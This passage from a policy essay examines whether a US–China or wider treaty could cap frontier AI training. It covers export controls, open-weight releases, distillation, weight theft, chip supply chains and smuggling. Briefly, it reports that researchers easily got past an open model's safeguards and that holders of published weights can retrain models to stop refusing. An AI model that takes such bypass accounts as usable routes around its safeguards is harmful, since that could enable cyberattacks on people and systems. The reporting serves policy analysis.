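A treaty binds states, which in turn bind their own firms. If the US government can make all five leading American developers obey a training cap, they count as one party to the deal. Several rival firms within one state may even be easier to restrain than the same number of states. A firm may be willing to stop if its competitors have to stop too, and a national law enforced by courts can guarantee that, whereas governments have no such authority above them.

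On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Lawfare* that the United States had applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model. They doubt that such controls can stop frontier AI from spreading abroad, but they think the United States can regulate its developers at home.

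The episode shows that the government can make a leading developer withdraw a product worldwide almost overnight, without a new law. It is weaker evidence that the government could impose a training cap, because the order applied to one company, concerned the sale of finished models, and kept Fable from foreign customers for less than three weeks. A cap would require all five developers to give up their plans for years, and their rivals and the government would need a way to check that they had. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the government has to improvise with powers meant for other purposes. Compliance Week argues that China is better prepared, because it has had rules on the release of models since 2023 and would need to add little to them.

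Firms also affect whether their government signs. In Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Trump administration appears torn between its usual preference for deregulation and a new interest in ad hoc control, while two of the companies concerned were preparing to go public. An industry that attracted $285.9 billion of private American investment in 2025 has many political allies. A treaty's supporters would have to win over or defeat any company that could persuade the Senate to reject it, even though the company would not be a party to the treaty. This makes agreement harder, even between just two states.

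Firms that work across borders are a harder case. OpenAI's Stargate project, which builds data centres, has partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway, according to Stanford HAI. The United States can order OpenAI not to train a forbidden model in Norway just as it can in Texas, so a deal would not have to bind the company separately in each country. But inspectors cannot enter a Norwegian data centre without Norway's consent. A host state may therefore be necessary for verification even if it could never train a frontier model itself, and the number of host states is growing faster than the number of countries with capable developers.

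A developer might also try to escape the agreement by moving abroad. This would be difficult for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the chips they use belong mostly to American cloud companies and would stay behind. Their researchers could leave more easily. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so other countries may find it easier to recruit them. But a state outside the agreement would still need a very large computing cluster for them to work on.

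### Has capability spread at all?

One could conclude from these figures that the feared spread has not happened. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American owners' share of compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, with no more than one from any other country.

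This objection is right for an agreement about the frontier. About as few states matter now as when people started to worry that the number would grow. The rise from 63% to 71% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, though, because all five owners are American and count as one state however they divide the chips.

Shares of the world's AI compute are also a poor guide to who can cross a fixed training-compute threshold, because the total is growing quickly. It has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that rate held between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the total grew about eightfold, and the compute of everyone outside the top five grew about sixfold even as their share fell from 37% to 29%. Training South Korea's A.X K1 took about a fiftieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. If SK Telecom's consortium expanded its training runs as fast as the world's compute has grown, it would cross 10²⁶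 FLOP in a little over three years, even without better algorithms, as long as it could keep buying chips.

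## Spread without training: open weights, distillation and theft

South Korea's consortium might need three years to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could download a model stronger than its own in an afternoon. States and firms can get capabilities they could not train themselves by downloading weights that a developer has published, training their own model on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*), or stealing unpublished weights.

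### Downloading, distilling and stealing

Published weights are usually free, so the downloader pays only to run them. The hardware to run the most capable ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars, according to Webster (2026), *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, but someone can rent it for a single job for much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attack a simulated company network. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October 2026, researchers used the newer GLM-5.3 to attack six releases of the Firefox browser, working from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each working attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

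A downloaded model gets no better unless its holder improves it, and it can do little without the software that lets it open files and run code. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher interviewed for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, thinks much of the danger lies in that software.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer has to pay for the answers and still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but it saves much of the cost of finding out how to produce good answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 this way on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

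It is hard to tell from outside how much of a follower's progress comes from imitation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 on a general index less than six months later. Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year would cut the compute needed only about threefold over that period. Distillation might explain some of the difference, but so might an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

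Distillation can copy only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's answers. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a set of Fable's answers would contain few good examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. That fits the evidence, but Moonshot may instead have put less work into cyber skills. Within a month of Kimi K3's release, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has much stronger cyber skills, so Z.ai either got past the American companies' blocks or didn't need their models' answers.

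Theft has no such limit. A thief gets everything the model can do, including what its developer blocks, and can take a model that was never released. Barnett gives the size of the top open models as one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it would have nine days to notice the theft. The thief has to carry out a skilled intrusion or bribe an employee, and then has the same hardware costs as someone who downloads an open model. Theft alone may not spread a model far, because a state that steals one has good reason to keep the advantage to itself. But thieves can also publish the weights, and the developer may never find out who has them.

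### How far behind the open models are

The *capability lag* of open-weight models is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open one matching it. AISI measured it for cyberattack skills in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

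AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When those two models appeared in April 2026, they made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced that August, partly matched them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers come to distrust free models. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model.

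Others have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI combines many tests into one general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for cyber skills alone. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Measurement | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
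| Public tests | Mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | Mid-2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI, cyber tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |

The rows on public and private tests come from a comparison across 17 tests, eight of them private (their questions are unpublished). Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and developers of open models seem to do so more. But some of the gap may come from how the tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores lower.

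Estimates of the lag also depend on how catching up is defined and measured. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the average lag from four months to six. Epoch AI also measures the lag on every day of the period, so its average includes the weeks between open releases, whereas AISI leaves them out by comparing release dates.

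Finally, a model can lag by different amounts in different skills. Raschka's 93 days would suggest that Moonshot is close behind the leaders, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the slightly older Kimi K3 far behind in July. Besides failing against the browser engine, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities. An ordinary customer would have got less from the American models. The institutes did not convert the gap into months.

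The measurements also show different trends. AISI found that the cyber lag was shrinking, but the general lag measured by Epoch AI rose slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. In the comparison across 17 tests, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, and has grown since.

All of these figures probably understate the true lag, because they are measured from the date outsiders can first test a closed model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and uses it internally until releasing it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the true lag is seven. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and if they start doing so for longer, the true lag will grow while the measured lag stays the same.

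If nobody restricts publication, the lag is roughly how long a new capability stays with the few companies that can train it. Even the longest estimate is under a year, and negotiating a treaty usually takes longer.

### Why release differs from cheaper training

When training gets cheaper, new developers appear one at a time. Each has to raise money, hire researchers, obtain chips and spend months on the work, which gives other governments some chance to notice. Those governments can respond by lowering a compute threshold or trying to bring the newcomer into the agreement. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, lets any number of actors obtain the model within days without doing anything conspicuous.

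AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights also permanently gives up its ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic could obey the US Commerce Department by switching off Mythos and Fable for every customer. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, even if Beijing ordered it to, because other people have copies of the weights.

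A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but once the weights are published, anyone who has them can often train it to stop refusing. Attackers may not need to retrain GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

A state that signs an agreement after its companies have published a dangerous model can offer less than it could have before, because it can promise to publish nothing more but can't take back what is already out. Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Chinese industry ministry figures reported in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). That total is a poor guide to how many people hold a frontier model, since it covers models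 of every size and can include many downloads by one user. But even a thousand holders would be far too many to negotiate with.

Published weights also help those who have them to build new models. AI Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese screen maker BOE built one for its factories on domestic open models. Both are harmless, but someone adapting a model for cyberattacks would also benefit from training that the original developer had already paid for.

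### Would a rule on release need many parties?

The strongest counterargument is that very few companies publish leading models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open models, most of which are Chinese. Four different companies made these models, but all four are under the Chinese government, and Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop them from publishing. Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind on Raschka's timeline, and Washington could bind Amazon. A rule against publishing dangerous models might therefore need only China and the United States to agree, however many people now download the models.

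When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, it noticed a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three well-known companies from other parts of the tech industry are now building their own models. This gives Chinese regulators more companies to oversee, but it doesn't increase the number of states that a treaty would have to include.

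A single company in a third country could defeat an agreement between the United States and China not to publish dangerous models. Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may publish a model that can write exploits as well as the best closed models do now, and every American and Chinese company complies. If a company elsewhere trains and publishes such a model two years later, anyone can get it, including people in the two countries who want to misuse it. If that company had instead exceeded a training cap and kept its model private, the two countries would have had one more rival to deal with.

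How soon such a company could appear depends on what outsiders lack, which may not be mainly compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading open model in December 2025, took only about twice as much compute as SK Telecom's A.X K1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about as well as Google's best model of June 2025, yet CNAS found the models from national projects far behind the frontier. Those projects were therefore probably short of good data and experienced researchers, which are easier to acquire than a hundredfold increase in chips.

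The rule would slow outsiders down, because most national projects that produce a model adapt a foreign open one, and they would have no new ones to adapt. They could still distil from closed models on sale unless the members also restricted who could buy access. The rule also wouldn't prevent someone from stealing a closed model and publishing it.

So the reply works for a rule that starts soon and covers capabilities nobody outside the two countries can yet train. As the cost of training falls, more countries can reach the forbidden level, and the agreement needs more parties. The rule delays the spread of a capability until the first outsider unwilling to follow it can train that capability. That delay could be several years for the most advanced skills, but it is zero for the skills GLM-5.3 already has.

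Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall also interviewed, similarly argues that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors once models are freely available elsewhere. This is a strong objection to the United States acting alone, but a weaker one to a joint rule, because China is currently the main source of such models outside the United States.

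### What the governments and publishers want

An agreement that needs only a few signatures might still be hard to reach. A ban on publishing model weights would hurt Chinese companies much more than American ones, whose best models are already closed. Webster explains that openness spreads Chinese technology abroad, attracts investors and talent to young companies, and undercuts expensive American rivals. It also lets others supply the chips to run the models, which helps companies that American export controls have left short of chips.

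In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because the same speech called for security and controllability and for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two, and that a cyber threat to China's own interests could change its position. By late November there was little sign of a change. That month People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised Moonshot for publishing the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and presented open models as a way for developing countries to get frontier capabilities cheaply.

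Z.ai has been a little more cautious. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. The delay shows that a Chinese developer will treat publication as a safety decision, but Anthropic's researchers got past the safeguards easily, which suggests that the two weeks achieved little.

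Alibaba offers the clearest sign of a leading Chinese developer closing its best models. Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the following spring, as available only through Alibaba's own service, although the company still publishes other Qwen models. In the United States, Meta has also become more closed. It published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but sells only access to Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not followed, so strong models can still be downloaded.

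The US government encourages some ways of spreading AI capability and objects to others. The Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative promotes open-weight models, while Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying an American model. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly did not cover open ones as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The scheme therefore left out the models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

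Hedlin wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on safer American open models, partly to make a deal with China easier. If the United States proposed limits on open models but had none capable enough to be covered, Beijing could see the proposal as a pretext for crippling China's AI industry. With strong open models on both sides, the two governments would be giving up comparable things. Hedlin may be right about the bargaining, but the plan would first add American publishers of open models at the frontier, and any models they released before the deal would remain available.

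## Control points in the chip supply chain and whether they are weakening

A downloaded model is useless without chips to run it, and training a better one takes thousands more. Only a few firms can make the best chips. As long as that remains true, the governments that host those firms can limit how much computing power everyone else gets.

### The stages of making an AI chip

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A factory, or *fab*, then prints the design onto silicon with *lithography* machines, which project patterns of light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which draws finer lines than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of older machines. Finer lines let more transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, fit into the same area. Other factories stack memory chips into *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor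 busy. Finally, *advanced packaging* joins the processor and the memory in one device.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the firms that dominate most of these stages, and Epoch AI describes their Chinese counterparts. Manufacturers name their processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser transistors.

| Stage | Leading firms | Where | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | Netherlands | None in production |
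| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, almost all of it | Taiwan | SMIC, at 5–7 nm |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival at similar scale | Taiwan | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC, both just starting |
| Chip design | Nvidia and a few others | Mostly United States | Huawei, Cambricon and others |

Making a leading AI chip requires every one of these stages, so the firms at any stage can stop production by withholding supply. The Dutch government could deny EUV machines to any country on its own, and South Korea and the United States could together do the same with HBM. To make leading chips despite these restrictions, a country would have to replace every stage it is denied.

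Denying a country chipmaking equipment has a longer effect than denying it chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a fab can produce chips for many. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Barnett co-wrote, therefore presumes that members may buy AI chips from one another but does not presume the same for chipmaking equipment. The concern was that a country might join, build its own supply chain and then leave.

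### How much Huawei can make

China is the only country close to having a second supply chain, and Huawei is its largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far faster, so Huawei's output would provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make more chips, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still expected this ratio to fall from 4% to 2%.

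Memory is the main shortage. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in large quantities. Most of the rest depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled later. Only about 240,000 chips have Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It thinks that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

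By 2028, that 1% would still amount to about a million H100-equivalents a year, enough to fill ten clusters of 100,000 chips, each at the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Foreign suppliers can limit how many models Chinese firms train and how many customers they serve, but they probably can't stop China from reaching a fixed capability, so an agreement to cap training needs China's consent whatever the Netherlands does.

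Counting in H100-equivalents overstates Huawei's computing capacity, because its software gets less out of each chip than Nvidia's does. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. If that problem persists, the million H100-equivalents will be considerably less useful for training than a million H100s.

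Other countries have even less of an alternative. Their best hope is for Huawei to export on a large scale, which seems unlikely while Chinese developers want more chips than it can make. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be far behind Nvidia, but it is more than half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. With that much output, China could supply any state that other suppliers had refused, so those suppliers would need Beijing's cooperation to keep chips from anyone.

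### Getting by without EUV

SMIC, the Chinese firm that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls. It uses DUV machines instead and builds up fine patterns through repeated exposures, which is slower, costlier and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

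According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Developers were training frontier models on H100s as recently as 2025, so enough Huawei chips could provide a dangerous amount of computing power.

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A first working chip would still be a long way from mass production. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. China should be faster because it knows the technology works and has hired people who have built it. Epoch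 AI expects the Chinese effort to succeed only after 2030.

Huawei's other route is to stack two layers of processor, which fits more transistors into the same footprint without finer lines. It is trying this on phone chips first and plans to use it for AI chips in 2030. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger, and so more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where 70% of small phone chips are usable, only 12% of the largest AI processors would be usable, and about 1% of stacks made from two of them. However, export controls do not cover most of the bonding equipment, so this route is more open to China than EUV is. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser chips in 2028.

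### Chips that cross the border anyway

Chinese firms also have smuggled foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and about as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips alleged to be diverted or missing in court cases and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the amount each appeared to sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, though both methods count some of the same chips and use some of the same press reports.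 The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Later evidence suggests that chips are still being smuggled into China. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

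*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, points out that export controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. In the cases it describes, investigators pieced together what had happened months or years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries or stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power, although they assume somebody can do all three.

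### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

The argument that export controls bought time rests on Huawei's weakness. The controls limit how many chips Huawei can produce by restricting memory and lithography, and how good those chips are by restricting fabrication. The Council on Foreign Relations says SMIC has been unable to move beyond 7 nm because of American and allied equipment controls. Smuggling has not undone the controls' effect. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

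Critics reply that the controls sped up the development of a second supply chain. Nvidia's software improved partly because frontier developers used it heavily and exposed its faults, and Chinese developers short of Nvidia chips now have a reason to do the same for Huawei's. Analysts also expect CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. And when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it, which suggests that getting more chips is not its only aim.

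Some of this would have happened without the controls, since Beijing had already subsidised its chip industry for years. But the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse domestic products, and young suppliers need buyers most. The most likely result is that China has less computing power in the 2020s than it would have had, but depends less on foreign suppliers in the 2030s. If so, those suppliers have a stronger bargaining position now than they will later, and the delay will be much less useful if nobody negotiates during it.

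### Washington's rules and its allies' objections

The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it made for China to comply with the rules. The US government tightened the controls in 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024.

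In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control chip exports to nearly every country. Its rule capped most countries' imports at roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years. The cap covered countries "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", in the words of Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A country could double its allowance by adopting American controls. Even the basic cap was within Barnett's range for training a frontier model, so the rule would have limited the size of newcomers' programmes more than the number of newcomers. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

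Policy towards China swung back and forth as well. The administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. By late 2026 it was allowing sales of the stronger H200 case by case, though Nvidia had stopped selling it there, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress was meanwhile close to writing stricter rules into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill:

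- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also target Chinese firms' use of such chips in data centres abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including equipment from the Netherlands and Japan.

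The MATCH Act matters most to the control points because it covers the advanced DUV machines that SMIC relies on and the servicing of those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). It depends on the cooperation of the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, which would have 150 days to match American controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply its own restrictions to their equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

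Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the US chip curbs bill went "way too far" and that the government would ask Washington not to enforce it. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators in Congress have already softened the bill, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning that work outright.

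The current dispute may end as earlier ones did. The Dutch government criticised American restrictions in 2023, but it introduced its own controls that year and has tightened them several times since. Still, because ASML is the only firm at this control point, the Dutch government has a veto, and it is objecting when the aim is only to restrain a rival of its main ally, the United States. It might be more willing to help enforce a treaty it had signed, or less willing if the treaty made ASML lose more customers.

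### Finding the chips that already exist

Control over the supply chain is control over future chips. It does nothing about the millions already in use, and Barnett considers those much harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten built their analysis of enforcement around this difference. They assume that an agreement puts AI chips into monitored facilities, and ask what its members must then do to make it work. They find three separate jobs:

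- *Preventing escape*: stopping anyone from using the monitored chips for forbidden work.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition*: making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
- *Detecting hidden capacity*: finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

As a last resort, members can cut the power to a facility if they no longer trust the monitoring, or halt production at the few fabs that make new chips if they lose track of those chips. These options would be very expensive, but they work at any compute threshold. Members have no comparable option for hidden chips, because they can't shut down a facility they haven't found.

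Detection therefore fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites cannot reliably find data centres below 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold comes from one analysis, in which an automated classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Small facilities are also far more numerous. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty that Barnett co-wrote would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a threshold over 600 times lower than the size satellites can reliably find.

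All this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tried to hide one. Sales records already link most of the world's AI chips to an owner and could probably account for much of the rest, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents untraced. Intelligence agencies may know more than public sources show, but a million H100-equivalents would be enough for a large secret programme. Even when the owner of some chips is known, their location may not be.

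If members did track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Each untracked chip sold before then makes that search harder, which strengthens Barnett's case for tracking chips early. Hidden chips would also matter less over time as they fail and fall behind newer ones, unless better algorithms make them more useful faster than they wear out. Nvidia has announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American audits, and the Chip Security Act would go further, but neither would reveal chips that smugglers have already delivered.

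### Training spread over many sites

The 10-megawatt figure is useful only if a forbidden training run needs one big facility. It usually does now, because the chips must exchange data constantly and long-distance links are slow, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect training across separate sites to become practical for at least some developers. Their example is a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. If splitting the run added 30% to its cost, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford the increase.

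Each of those sites would draw about 5 megawatts, which is less than satellites can reliably detect. Monitors would have to watch many more buildings, most of them uninvolved in any violation, and the agreement would affect many more owners and host states. Barnett suggests several responses, including limits on the memory in an unmonitored cluster, a lower cap on its size, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. Each would make the regime more intrusive. But spreading out a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so control over new chips would still constrain it.

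### How long the control points may last

China will probably not have EUV lithography, or the advanced fabrication that depends on it, until about 2030. This estimate rests on one research group's forecast, one news report about a secretive project, and the long time ASML itself took to develop EUV, so it could easily be off by a few years either way. New chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, which suggests that a later date is more likely than an earlier one.

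Memory is the tightest constraint on China today, but it will loosen sooner than lithography. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM), counting only what Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. After that, Huawei's main problem will be how much computing it can get out of each chip, which depends heavily on lithography. South Korea's cooperation would then matter less than it does now, and the Netherlands' would matter more. Chip design is no longer a barrier for China, because several Chinese firms design their own chips.

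The suppliers' control over states other than China should last until Huawei has chips to spare, which seems unlikely before 2030. It could end sooner if a supplier government lost interest in enforcing it, and US policy reversals since 2025 make that at least as plausible as a technical breakthrough in Shenzhen. It is already becoming harder to know where chips are. Even if perfect tracking began in 2027, inspectors would still have to find several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

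## What theory and experiments say about the number of parties

If the chip suppliers lose control of the market, an agreement will need the consent of states that its members can now refuse to supply with chips. According to premise 5, each additional state makes an agreement harder to reach and keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes a similar argument that David Hume made in 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people could hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

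The economist Mancur Olson turned the idea into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which considers goods, such as clean air, that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them. Suppose a contribution costs $100 and produces $1,000 of benefit, spread evenly over the group. In a group of five, the contributor gets back $200 and gains by paying, but in a group of 50 they get back only $20 and do better as a *free rider*, who benefits without contributing.

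Safety from a catastrophic AI model fits this example badly, because one country's safety leaves no less for the others. But a developer's share of the benefit can still shrink as the number of developers grows, because each one accounts for less of the racing. If one of two equal developers stops, half of the racing stops, compared with only 2% if there are 50, though the developer that stops gives up just as much.

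### Bargaining, monitoring and punishment

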